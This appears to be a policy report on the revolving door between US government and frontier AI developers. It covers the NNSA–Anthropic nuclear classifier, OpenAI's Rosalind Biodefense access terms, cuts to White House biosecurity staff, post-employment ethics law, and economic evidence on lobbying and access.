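Under these rules, information travels much more easily from a company to the government than back. An adviser can suggest that the company send a test result to the office that holds the relevant intelligence. That office can compare the result with that intelligence, but may not be able to tell the company what it found. For the company to learn anything specific, the agency has to write a version of its findings that people without clearances may read.

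### The nuclear partnership

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the best public example of an agency doing this. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even at a private company. A developer cannot simply write its own test of whether a model could design a warhead, because the correct answers might be secret.

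The partnership began in April 2024, when NNSA specialists started trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. They later tested its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this work was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

Anthropic gained access to that environment through Amazon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Amazon formed a partnership with US intelligence agencies in 2013 that led to a cloud service for classified material, and that it invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. Amazon had therefore already solved the problem of computing with classified material, which a former official might otherwise have helped with.

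After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. The NNSA listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier.

The two sides then had to test the classifier, but the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. They used invented conversations instead, which Anthropic generated from NNSA examples. Anthropic ran the classifier on them, and the NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic then improved the classifier and repeated the process. The test set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

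According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts. It did not flag any harmless ones. Anthropic put overall accuracy at 96.2%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged as many as 4% of harmless conversations could still have got all 80 right by luck. Dangerous users are so rare that at that rate most flags would be false alarms.

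Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic and found false alarms. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic said it would share the method with the other members of the Frontier Model Forum.

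Anthropic's advisory council did not exist until August 2025, sixteen months after the testing began, so it cannot be credited with the partnership. Anthropic announced the council less than a week after announcing the classifier. One member, Jill Hruby, headed the NNSA when the agency started testing Claude, so she was on the government's side of the partnership before she advised the company. There is no public evidence that she arranged the tests or worked on the classifier after joining the council.

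### Why biology is harder

Much of the NNSA's value to Anthropic came from secrets that no company could lawfully collect. Biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules, and since 1985 US policy has been to leave the results of basic research unrestricted wherever possible. Governments hold secrets about biological weapons, but these mainly concern who has worked on them, how far they got and what stopped them. A company can write much of a biology test from published papers with the help of contractors, so it needs the government more for its threat model than for the science.

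Another difficulty is that many people have legitimate reasons to ask about biology. Few people outside the weapons complex need to know how to design a warhead, so a list of warning signs can be fairly specific, but a similar list for biology would also describe many vaccine researchers, hospital laboratories and students. Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August 2026 because they had blocked legitimate requests.

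The NNSA also has the expertise and authority for nuclear weapons, whereas expertise and authority for biological risks are spread across the government. In the RAND podcast, Guerra divided these risks into three kinds: AI could make it easier to acquire a weapon, help someone get round controls on materials, or help design an organism that does not exist in nature. Intelligence agencies look for people who want weapons. The health and agriculture departments regulate laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and the White House science office wrote the last policy on screening DNA orders. A single test result might concern all of these offices without any one of them being responsible for it.

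### Tests, a summit and briefings

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute come closest to doing for biology what the NNSA did for nuclear weapons. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), their voluntary work with Anthropic began as consultation and grew into a continuing arrangement that let both institutes test systems at several stages of development. Early access helps because a company can still change its safeguards easily before launch.

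CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, and the British institute is also part of a civilian department. Unlike the NNSA, neither institute runs a weapons programme. They also don't collect intelligence on foreign programmes, so they have to get knowledge of weapons from other parts of government. Both institutes also depend on people who can leave, as Guerra did.

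OpenAI has also contacted the US government directly. In summer 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, the company briefed the Trump administration. That July it invited more than 50 government experts to a summit at its San Francisco headquarters on using its systems for biological defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had recently held a series of briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies.

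There is little public evidence about these briefings. The August account came from one unnamed person who knew about the meetings. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in May, on background and without a named spokesperson, that it had briefed the White House and several agencies on its plans for government access. Neither account covers what the officials concluded or whether they acted on the briefings.

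The reports do not credit any former official with setting up the summit or the briefings. Katrina Mulligan may well have helped, given her job at OpenAI for Government, and meetings like these usually start with private calls. Driscoll joined OpenAI too late to have been involved as an employee.

### Who gets Rosalind Biodefense

When OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May 2026, it set different terms for outside developers and government partners.

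| | Outside developers | Government partners |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Universities, non-profits, small and medium-sized companies, and other qualified teams, from any country | Selected US and allied bodies with approved public-health or biodefence missions |
| What they get | Free use of the model in their own software, and help with launching it | Access to the model for their own work |
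| Examples of use | Modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks, screening, protective measures other than drugs | Early warning, planning for outbreaks, diagnostics, vaccines and drugs |
| Conditions | Applicants must describe their biosecurity and access controls; OpenAI favours projects that share their results | Defined tasks, authorised users, data protection, and expert review of the model's scientific output |

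Developers can apply to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* at any time. OpenAI asks them who will do the work, what they will build and how they will keep it secure. Rejected applicants get no detailed explanation but can apply again. Under its plan for this work, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI can narrow or revoke access as circumstances change. Approved uses exclude planning or conducting dangerous gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that could make them more harmful.

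Three of the first users are large institutions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is combining the model with supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests to design treatments for new threats. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen altered enzymes for drugs and for studying biological threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is using it to speed up work on epidemic vaccines, including one for a strain of Ebola that has no licensed vaccine.

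A former biodefence official could help vet applicants, but it is not publicly known who reviews the applications. OpenAI names several partner organisations but no adviser.

The terms give OpenAI considerable influence over how the government uses its model. A little over a week before the launch, President Trump had postponed an executive order hours before he was due to sign it. The order would have created a government process for reviewing the most powerful models before release. Buntz notes that OpenAI was setting its own terms for early government access in biology after the government had declined to set common ones. Some control by the company makes sense, because a stolen or carelessly handled login could expose a powerful model. But an agency that builds its outbreak planning around GPT-Rosalind would have to accept that OpenAI can change the terms.

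### A White House team of 30, then sometimes nobody

By the end of President Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity. They coordinated the agencies involved and gave scientific advice to senior officials. Cuts and reorganisations quickly shrank the team after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. At times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity, according to three former officials who spoke to *The Washington Post*.

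The White House relied instead on a few people who came and went. They included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time worker from RAND, two CIA employees with little experience of the subject, and an Air Force doctor who had advised the White House medical office. The fellow could not have read classified intelligence about the threat, and the CIA employees might have struggled to judge the biology.

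The White House also removed all the staff of its pandemic office and closed a health security unit in the National Security Council. The Department of Homeland Security and the office of the Director of National Intelligence broke up teams that dealt with biological threats. Biodefence spending peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, according to the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank. In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut $356 million from the health department's preparedness agency, though it spared work on countermeasures and the national stockpile of medical supplies.

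Policy slowed as well. The administration revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had called for stronger biological safeguards. It also ordered a new version of the policy on screening DNA buyers, due by August 2025, but this had not appeared a year later. This may be the most serious delay, because a DNA supplier could stop an attacker whom an AI model had already helped.

The administration responds that it is strengthening the policy it inherited. A White House official called the Biden-era policy inadequate and technically limited, despite the number of people who had worked on it, and said the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing". The official cited more than a year of policy work, including the AI Action Plan of summer 2025, but did not answer questions about staffing.

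The reply has some merit, because a large team can write a weak policy. The staffing figures also come from unnamed former officials, who may want to defend their old offices. But several of them worked for both administrations, and the White House did not dispute their account. Friedrichs, who ran the pandemic office under Biden, said on the record that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared.

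### What has come back

Some capacity has returned. The White House revived the pandemic office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. In August, Politico reported on a new biosecurity initiative involving the White House cyber office and a senior health official. Concern about AI had grown in the spring, when new models proved able to break into computer networks. Officials who had wanted fewer rules for AI became more willing to examine models before release.

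It is unclear how far the rebuilding has gone. On 2 September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still urged Trump to restore the White House's capacity. By November the pandemic office had a director, Sara Brenner, but the post of US coordinator for global health security was vacant, according to KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*.

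The White House cyber office has been changing too. On 23 November, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would run it temporarily, while keeping his intelligence and AI duties, until the Senate considered a permanent director. According to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*, the White House said two days later that it would move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council and add experts. The hiring it described was for cybersecurity and engineering. A biosecurity initiative may get less attention while the office leading it lacks a permanent head and is being reorganised.

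### When the company briefs an empty office

Suppose an AI company finds that a model can guide novices through a laboratory step that most of them used to fail. The company's adviser, a former White House official, knows which official to call, but that official has left and nobody has replaced them. The adviser may reach someone more senior through old friendships, but that person would need a biologist to explain whether the result matters, and might have to ask the company for one.

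An adviser's contacts become less useful as the people they know leave their posts, and the most recent cuts affected the offices a biodefence specialist would know best. A former cyber or nuclear official may now have more people to call, which gives companies another reason to prefer one even when the risk is biological.

A short-staffed government also comes to depend on what companies tell it. When OpenAI briefs an agency, it chooses which results to present and how to explain them. An experienced biologist might ask what the novices could do without the model, or which tests the company had left out, but an official without that background may have to accept the company's summary. That summary can mislead even if the company is honest, since its staff may have missed something, and OpenAI also wants the same agencies to use GPT-Rosalind. The July 2025 summit covered how OpenAI's models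 could help with defence, so the company was warning officials about a danger while offering them a product that might reduce it.

Panjabi wants independent evaluators to test models before release so that the government does not have to rely on voluntary disclosure. He criticises the White House's voluntary accord with leading AI companies because it largely lets the companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

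The government still has some experts. CAISI tests models, and the national laboratories employ biologists who could question a company's claims closely. But three of the laboratories best placed to do so, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, have OpenAI's models deployed on site, and Livermore is one of the first users of Rosalind Biodefense.

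## The rules on moving from government to an AI company

US law rarely stops a former official from joining an AI company, and most could start the day after they leave government. The law mainly restricts what they can say to their former colleagues on the company's behalf. For example, a former official can often plan a company's bid for a contract but not attend the meeting where the company asks for it. Similarly, an adviser who knows which office to tell about a dangerous test result may not be allowed to contact that office.

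Three federal laws limit people who have left office, and a fourth covers those who still serve, including part-time.

| Law | Who it covers | What it bars | How long | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 207 of title 18 | Anyone who worked in the executive branch | Trying to influence an agency or court, for someone else, about a contract or case they worked on | For life | Prison, fine or civil penalty |
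| | The same people | The same, for a contract or case pending under them in their last year | 2 years | The same |
| | Senior officials, including generals | Trying to influence their former department on any matter | 1 year | The same |
| | Cabinet members and top White House staff | The same, and also contact with senior appointees in other departments | 2 years | The same |
| Section 2104 of title 41 | Officials who managed or decided on a contract above $10 million | Taking pay from that contractor | 1 year from the role or decision | Civil penalty |
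| Section 1045 of the 2018 defence authorization act | Generals, admirals and senior civilians from the Defense Department | Lobbying senior Pentagon officials, or other senior officials about the Pentagon's contracts and lawsuits | 1 or 2 years, by rank | None in the law |
| Section 208 of title 18 | Current officials, including part-time ones | Working on matters that affect their own or their employer's finances | While they serve | The same as section 207 |

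The criminal penalty for breaking section 207 or 208 is up to one year in prison, or five for a wilful offence. The government can also seek a civil penalty of $50,000 per violation or the amount of the payment, whichever is larger.

Congress last amended section 207 in 2018, according to the history in a 2026 copy of the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. Presidents can add their own limits. President Biden ordered his appointees to sign an ethics pledge that went further than the law, and President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term.

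### Contact with former colleagues

The permanent ban in section 207 applies to a "particular matter" involving specific parties, such as a contract, lawsuit or licence application, that the official worked on personally and substantially. It applies whoever the official later works for, so someone who helped the Army award a software contract to one company could not later challenge that contract on behalf of a rival.

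Broad policy does not count as a matter of this kind, so a biodefence official who helped write general rules for screening DNA orders could later argue about those rules for an AI company. If the official had been senior, the one-year ban would first bar them from raising the rules with their old department.

The two-year ban can apply to an agency head who never worked on a contract personally, as long as the contract was pending under their responsibility in their last year in government and they knew this or should have known.

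Either ban could apply to Jill Hruby, the Anthropic adviser who led the National Nuclear Security Administration when it began testing the company's models. If the testing arrangement counts as a matter with specific parties and she took part in it personally, she can never argue Anthropic's side of it to the government. If she left it to her staff, the two-year ban would probably apply until January 2027. Either way, she could still advise Anthropic about the arrangement.

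A former senator may not lobby either house of Congress for two years after leaving. Jon Tester, who also sits on Anthropic's council, left the Senate in January 2025. He can explain a defence bill to Anthropic and contact the Pentagon for the company, but he cannot ask a senator to change the bill on its behalf until January 2027. Section 207's bans on executive officials and section 1045 limit former Pentagon officials' lobbying of the Pentagon but not of Congress.

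### The Pentagon's longer ban on lobbying

Section 1045 places further limits on senior officials who left the Defense Department after 12 December 2017. The Department of Defense's *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020) sets a lobbying ban of one year for one-star and two-star officers and two years for three-star and four-star officers. The ban lasts one year for most senior civil servants, and two years for those in the highest tiers and all Senate-confirmed civilians.

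DeLacy (2018), in *New Post-Employment Restrictions for Certain DoD Officials*, read the ranks less strictly than the department does, putting the two lowest levels of presidential appointee in the one-year group. The difference affects the assistant secretary in charge of biodefence, whose post is at one of those levels. A former holder of that post would be wise to follow the department's reading.

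The ban covers contact with generals, admirals and political appointees, but not with career civil servants. This makes little difference in the first year, because section 207 bars former senior officials from lobbying anyone in their old department. In the second year, a former general may ask a career official to buy a company's software, but may not ask the political appointee whom that official reports to.

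Section 1045 also bars lobbying senior officials elsewhere, such as at the White House, about matters in which the Defense Department is a party. This part of the ban covers preparation as well as contact, so a former general may not research an argument for a colleague to take to the White House about a Pentagon contract. On the department's reading, the same general may do that research if the colleague is going to the Pentagon. However, the law firm Wiley, in *2018 NDAA Imposes Sweeping New Revolving Door Restrictions on Lobbying Activities*, thought the ban would generally include behind-the-scenes work that supports direct contacts.

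Section 1045 exempts several kinds of communication. A former official may give officials specific information in writing when they ask for it, respond to a public request for bids, testify to Congress or speak in public. The former official may also take part in technical discussions that an existing contract requires, but may not use them to seek another contract.

The most useful exemption for biodefence, in section 207, covers communications made solely to provide scientific or technological information, if they follow procedures the agency accepts. It also applies to section 1045. A former biodefence official could probably use it to explain a worrying test result to old colleagues, but it would no longer apply if the official also asked them to buy the company's model or relax a rule.

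### Pay from a contractor

Section 2104 of title 41, the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on former official's acceptance of compensation from contractor*, is the only one of these laws that can stop someone from taking a job. It applies to people closely involved in a contract worth more than $10 million, including the contracting officer, the programme manager, the leaders of the teams that evaluated the bids, and anyone who personally decided to award the contract or approve a large payment. For one year, they may not take pay from that contractor as an employee, officer, director or consultant.

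The one-year wait starts from the official's role or decision, so someone who approved a large payment 11 months before leaving government would have to wait only one more month.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both had Defense Department agreements worth up to $200 million, so the officials who chose them could easily have handled awards above the threshold. A general who only used the models would not be covered. The law lets a former official work for a division or affiliate of the contractor that makes different products, but this exception would seldom help at a frontier developer, which sells much the same models to all its customers.

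A former programme manager who wrongly accepts $400,000 from a developer could face a penalty of up to $850,000, which is $50,000 plus twice the pay. If the company knew that the payment broke the law, it could owe up to $500,000 plus twice the pay, or $1.3 million.

### Advice that stays inside the company

A former official can lawfully share most of what they know with the company. On their first day at work, a former Army official can explain how the Army chooses software, who has to approve a purchase and which arguments are likely to fail, as long as this reveals no secrets. A colleague can then contact the Army, but the former official must not use the colleague as a messenger, for instance by having them tell the Army whose view they are passing on.

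Behind-the-scenes advice is unlawful in a few cases. For a year after leaving government, a former official who worked on a trade or treaty negotiation may not use confidential information from it to advise anyone about the continuing talks. During that year, former senior officials also may not help a foreign government influence US decisions. Section 1045 also bans helping to prepare some contacts with officials outside the Pentagon.

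Lobbying registration discloses little about advice given inside a company. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their time for that employer on lobbying over three months. An adviser who spends six hours of a 40-hour week on lobbying is at 15%, so the company does not have to list them. Nor does it have to list one who never contacts an official. Section 1045 has no such threshold, so a retired general can violate it with a single phone call, even if they are not a registered lobbyist.

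This gap is a bigger problem in sales than in safety work. A former acquisition official who coaches a sales team can give a company much of the advantage that the contact bans are meant to prevent. But the gap also lets a biodefence specialist build threat models, write tests and judge safeguards without waiting a year. A law barring all advice would stop the coaching and also keep recent knowledge of biological threats from the people who decide which questions a model may answer.

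### Driscoll's possible tasks at OpenAI

Rogelberg reports that Gwanhoo Lee, a business-school professor, thinks Dan Driscoll's appointment at OpenAI could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. How serious those concerns are depends on the tasks the company gives him. *Ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll joins OpenAI* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the White House confirmed his resignation as Army secretary on 31 August 2026 and that President Trump named an acting successor on 3 September. If Driscoll formally left in early September, his one-year bans end around September 2027 and his two-year bans around September 2028.

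An Army secretary ranks below the Cabinet, so he is in the one-year group under section 207. At his level, that ban probably covers the whole Defense Department, not only the Army. He is in the two-year group under section 1045 because the Senate confirmed him.

| Possible task | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to OpenAI's staff what soldiers need from software | Allowed | The advice stays inside the company |
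| Help colleagues plan a pitch to the Army | Allowed | Neither law bars preparing others to contact the Pentagon |
| Ask a general to buy an OpenAI product | Barred until about September 2028 | Section 207 in the first year, section 1045 in both |
| Ask a career civil servant at the Pentagon to buy it | Barred until about September 2027 | Section 207; section 1045 does not cover career officials |
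| Ask the White House to intervene over a Pentagon contract, or research the case for a colleague | Contact barred until about September 2028, and so is the research | Section 1045 |
| Ask a senator to support more spending on military AI | Allowed | Neither law covers lobbying Congress |
| Persuade an allied government to use OpenAI's models | Allowed | He is not contacting the US government |
| Help an allied government change a US decision | Barred until about September 2027 | Section 207's limit on helping foreign governments |
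| Discuss an existing OpenAI contract with another US agency | Depends on undisclosed facts | Whether he worked on it, or it was pending under him |
| Contact the federal firearms agency for OpenAI | Depends on undisclosed facts | When he stopped running it |

The law allows most of the job as OpenAI described it, but it limits which US officials he can lobby and on what subjects.

The contract row matters because OpenAI agreed in February 2026, while Driscoll was in office, to deploy its models on the Defense Department's classified network (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*). The agreement was with the wider department, and there is no public evidence that Driscoll took part. If he did so personally and substantially, he can never represent OpenAI on it. If it was only pending under his responsibility in his last year in office, he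 must wait two years before doing so.

His wider work with companies raises the same question. He led multibillion-dollar partnerships with private firms to modernise bases and logistics, according to Vipers, in *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role*. Those partnerships would matter if OpenAI wanted him to speak to the government about one of them. If he had personally awarded OpenAI a contract above $10 million, section 2104 would also have delayed his pay, but nothing public suggests that he did.

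Driscoll was also acting director of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns to Ex-Army Secretary for Cybersecurity Counsel* (2026). If he held that post during his last year in government, the one-year ban could also cover the bureau and perhaps the rest of the Justice Department.

It is also unclear when he and OpenAI began to discuss a job. Once an official is negotiating with a possible employer, Section 208 treats the employer's financial interests as the official's own. If the talks began while he was in office, he had to stay out of Army decisions that would affect OpenAI. The rule did not apply if they began after he left.

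### A biodefence adviser on a government committee

Section 208 of the U.S. Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, is more likely to affect biodefence specialists, who often advise government and companies at the same time. It applies to "special Government employees", people an agency expects to employ for no more than 130 days a year. Many members of federal advisory committees have this status.

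In a hypothetical case, Dr Reed, a retired Pentagon biodefence official, works two days a week for a frontier developer and sits on a federal committee that advises on biological threats. The committee cannot make decisions, but section 208 covers advice and recommendations as well as decisions.

When the committee discusses whether an agency should pay Reed's employer to model disease outbreaks, she has to recuse herself by staying out of the discussion, drafting and vote. An official summary, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, lists the people and organisations whose finances count as the official's own, including a spouse, a minor child and any organisation where the official is an officer, director, trustee or employee. Reed would also have to recuse herself from discussing a rival's bid for the same work, since her employer gains if the rival loses.

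The next month the committee considers whether all frontier developers should test their models for biological uplift before release. Testing would affect the costs of Reed's employer and its competitors in much the same way. According to ethics training from the Department of Health and Human Services, members of such committees may usually take part in general matters like this, even if their outside employer has an interest in them, as long as the matter does not affect that employer differently from others in its class. Reed would have to withdraw if the proposal set a standard that only her employer could meet.

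If Reed owned shares in the developer, she would also have to recuse herself from the discussion of testing, unless another exemption applied or the agency gave her a waiver. The existing exemption covers the interest that comes from her job, not from owning shares. To grant a waiver, the agency must certify that its need for her services outweighs the potential conflict (*5 C.F.R. Subpart C*), and an agency short of biologists might well do so.

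A broad discussion of the country's pandemic preparedness would not require recusal, because it does not focus on particular companies or a single industry.

Reed would also face less criminal risk if she sat on the company's advisory council as an outside consultant. She would not be an officer, director, trustee or employee, so the company's finances would not automatically count as hers. She would still have a conflict, because her own fees and shares would count. A separate ethics rule would also require her to step aside, or get permission, when a reasonable person would question her impartiality towards a company she had recently advised.

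Section 208 covers only the executive branch. It probably does not apply to Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, the two members of Anthropic's council who were also on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, because the commission belongs to the legislative branch.

After leaving the committee, Reed could never represent the developer on a specific contract she had worked on there. But the one-year ban on contacting the agency would not apply if she had served fewer than 60 days in her last year, as most committee members do.

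### Enforcement

The Department of Defense acknowledges that section 1045 "does not include an enforcement penalty or process". The inspector general can receive complaints, and officials may decide whether a breach should affect a purchase or someone's employment. But a retired general has no government job to lose, so the most effective threat is probably to the company's contracts.

A newer law passed by Congress restricts Pentagon contractors that retain lobbyists who also work for Chinese military companies. The Pentagon published guidance on the law in July 2026 (Kelner, Freling and colleagues, 2026, *Defense Department Publishes Guidance Page Concerning Restrictions on Defense Contractors*). An AI developer that wants defence work therefore has to ask its outside consultants about their other clients.

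Violating Section 207 is a crime, but prosecutors must prove that the former official knowingly made the contact and meant to influence a decision. In 1988 a jury convicted Lyn Nofziger, a former aide to President Reagan, of illegally lobbying the White House soon after he left it. An appeals court overturned the conviction the next year because prosecutors had not proved that he knew the facts that made his lobbying illegal. Most such contacts happen in calls and private meetings, which neither side has much reason to report.

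Negotiating for a job while in office can leave better evidence. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force acquisition official, discussed a job with Boeing while she was negotiating with the company over tanker aircraft. Emails recorded some of the approach. She pleaded guilty in 2004 to conspiring to break the conflict-of-interest law and received a nine-month prison sentence.

These cases show that prosecution is possible, but not how often people break the rules. Few convictions could mean that former officials obey the law or that nobody catches those who break it.

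### The British approach

In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules require former ministers and the most senior officials to seek advice before taking each new job in the two years after they leave office. The reviewer can recommend a waiting period and conditions, and usually publishes its advice. A two-year ban on lobbying the government is standard.

Under the usual conditions, a former minister should also not help a company with bids for British government contracts, even behind the scenes. Section 207 would allow an American former official to give that behind-the-scenes help. The former prime minister Rishi Sunak accepted limits on his work when he became an adviser to Anthropic in 2025.

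Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments reviewed these moves. The government then abolished it and gave former ministers' cases to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards and senior officials' cases to the Civil Service Commission. It also said that ministers who seriously broke the rules would have to repay their severance money. But the rules still have no criminal penalty, and someone who ignores the advice mainly risks bad publicity.

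## Does the revolving door distort policy?

The ethics rules reflect a suspicion that moves between government and industry change policy. Economists have good evidence that companies pay for former officials' contacts. They have much weaker evidence on how far those contacts change policy, and hardly any on the kind of safety advice a biodefence specialist might give. The question is difficult partly because the same career move can harm the public in several ways, or help it.

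### Four mechanisms

An official might spend five years writing federal rules on DNA orders and then join a frontier AI developer. She may have gone easy on the developer while in office because she hoped for the job. The developer may want her because her old colleagues still take her calls. She and the company may have come to think alike after years in the same meetings, so that policy suited the company without anyone doing a favour. Or the company may need her knowledge of how people try to get round DNA screening.

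| Mechanism | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Favours in office | Her decisions favoured the company that later hired her over similar companies | She was as strict as colleagues who stayed in government, or stricter |
| Sale of access | Her value to the company falls when her contacts lose power | Her value stays the same after they leave |
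| Shared outlook | Her views moved towards the company's as she worked with it, and so did those of colleagues who never left | She held the same views long before she met anyone from the company |
| Useful expertise | The company changes a test or safeguard on her advice, and people who disagree with the company also consult her | The company gives her no technical work |

All four can be true of one person. Shared outlook is probably the hardest to establish, because people tend to join companies they already agree with. An official's writing from before she had any dealings with the company is the best evidence of whether her views changed.

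### Favours for a future employer

Patent examiners are good subjects for studying favours because they make many similar decisions that researchers can compare. In 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues examined the careers of more than 300 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Overall, the results were consistent with lawyers pursuing cases more aggressively when they wanted private-sector jobs, presumably to show potential employers how good they were. However, the study found some signs of favouritism among lawyers based in Washington. The hope of a private-sector job can therefore make a regulator's enforcement tougher or weaker, depending on what future employers value.

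*Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a Defense Department product manager who looked for a job at Amazon in 2017 while working on a large cloud-computing contract. The inspector general found that he had failed to disclose the job talks and had made false statements about them. The Justice Department declined to prosecute. Microsoft, not Amazon, won the contract in 2019, so a serious conflict of interest does not always win the contract for the company involved.

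### The cost of losing a senator

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) separates access from general ability by comparing what clients pay a senator's former staffer for lobbying before and after the senator leaves office. The departure doesn't change the lobbyist's ability or experience, so if clients suddenly pay less, they were probably paying for the connection.

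The economists matched lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 with the career histories of former congressional staff. In that period, 88 lobbyists saw a senator they had worked for leave Congress, and 145 saw a House member they had worked for leave. The economists compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the departure with that of lobbyists whose former employers belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed in Congress.

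Lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office, a loss of about $182,000 a year for a typical former staffer. The drop came within six months. Revenue had not been declining beforehand, and it was still about 20% lower three years later. For lobbyists who had worked for a member of the House, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance.

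The loss also depended on the senator's power. A lobbyist's revenue fell by 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and by 31% for the Appropriations Committee. In the House, it fell by 35% when the departing member had sat on the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee. Lobbyists whose former employers sat on none of the most powerful committees had no measurable loss.

This is strong evidence that clients pay for connections, but Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of what the clients got in return. A company might pay for access without changing any votes. Part of the lost revenue may also reflect a kind of expertise. A former aide knows how one senator thinks and which arguments will work, and that knowledge loses its value when the senator leaves.

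### Contacts and subject knowledge

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) asked how much lobbyists' contacts matter compared with their knowledge. They used records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign, and as a specialist if the lobbyist worked on a narrow range of issues.

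When a legislator moved to a new committee, for example from health to defence, lobbyists connected to that legislator became more likely to start working on the new committee's issues. This is hard to explain by expertise alone, since a legislator's move does not give a lobbyist expertise in a new subject.

But Bertrand and colleagues also found signs that politicians wanted information. About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a politician belonged to the opposing party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. A politician who wants to learn has a reason to consult experts from the other party, because two advisers with opposite biases can expose each other's exaggerations. A politician who only wanted favours would have little reason to cross party lines more often for experts than for non-specialists.

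Clients in the study paid more for lobbyists' contacts than for their expertise. The average client report recorded $63,200 in fees. Including a lobbyist connected to a relevant politician added 8–10%, or roughly $5,100 to $6,300, while including a relevant specialist added only 3–5%, or about $1,900 to $3,200. Teams with White House experience commanded the largest premium, about 20%.

The result is mixed, and lobbyists' fees may make it look more damning than it is, because clients pay more for whatever is scarce. If many lobbyists understand biotechnology but only two know the committee chair well, those two will charge more, even if the chair learns more from the others.

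Neither study measured whether policy became worse for the public. Bombardini and Trebbi's review *Empirical Models of Lobbying* treats the extent of that distortion as one of the main questions economists have not answered.

### Former officials at defence contractors

In its 2021 report, GAO matched Defense Department personnel records with tax data to count the department's recent officials working at 14 of its largest contractors. It found 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials there in 2019. About 94% were acquisition officials, such as programme managers and contracting officers. The other 102 were senior officials, including 75 generals and admirals.

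Companies that develop weapons employed nearly all of the 1,718 former officials. Raytheon employed 315, while the five contractors that mainly sold commercial goods and services employed at most 88 in total. The 1,718 made up about 0.11% of the contractors' combined workforce and 1.7% of the roughly 100,000 senior and acquisition officials who left the department between 2014 and 2019.

The contractors did not know how many of these former officials they employed. The ten that gave GAO personnel data reported 816, but GAO's own method found 1,149 at the same companies. A company that doesn't know which employees the lobbying rules cover cannot easily ensure that they comply.

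An earlier GAO study had found 2,435 former officials at a larger group of companies. None of these figures measures influence. POGO's *revolving door needs repair* records that GAO said the information it obtained from contractors was not designed to identify improprieties. A former acquisition official may steer contracts to a new employer, or stop the company from proposing something the military cannot use. GAO noted that the Defense Department benefits too, because it communicates more easily with contractors who employ people who know how it works.

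### From lobbying to safety advice

The lobbying results apply best to former officials who contact government for a company, and poorly to those who help the company write a threat model.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied only lobbying firms and left out people who lobby for their own employer, because company accounts do not show what an individual lobbyist earns. Most of the officials who have joined OpenAI and Anthropic work for the company itself or sit on a board or council. The study covered former congressional staff, whereas biodefence officials mostly come from government agencies. The economists thought that people from agencies might rely less on connections and more on expertise.

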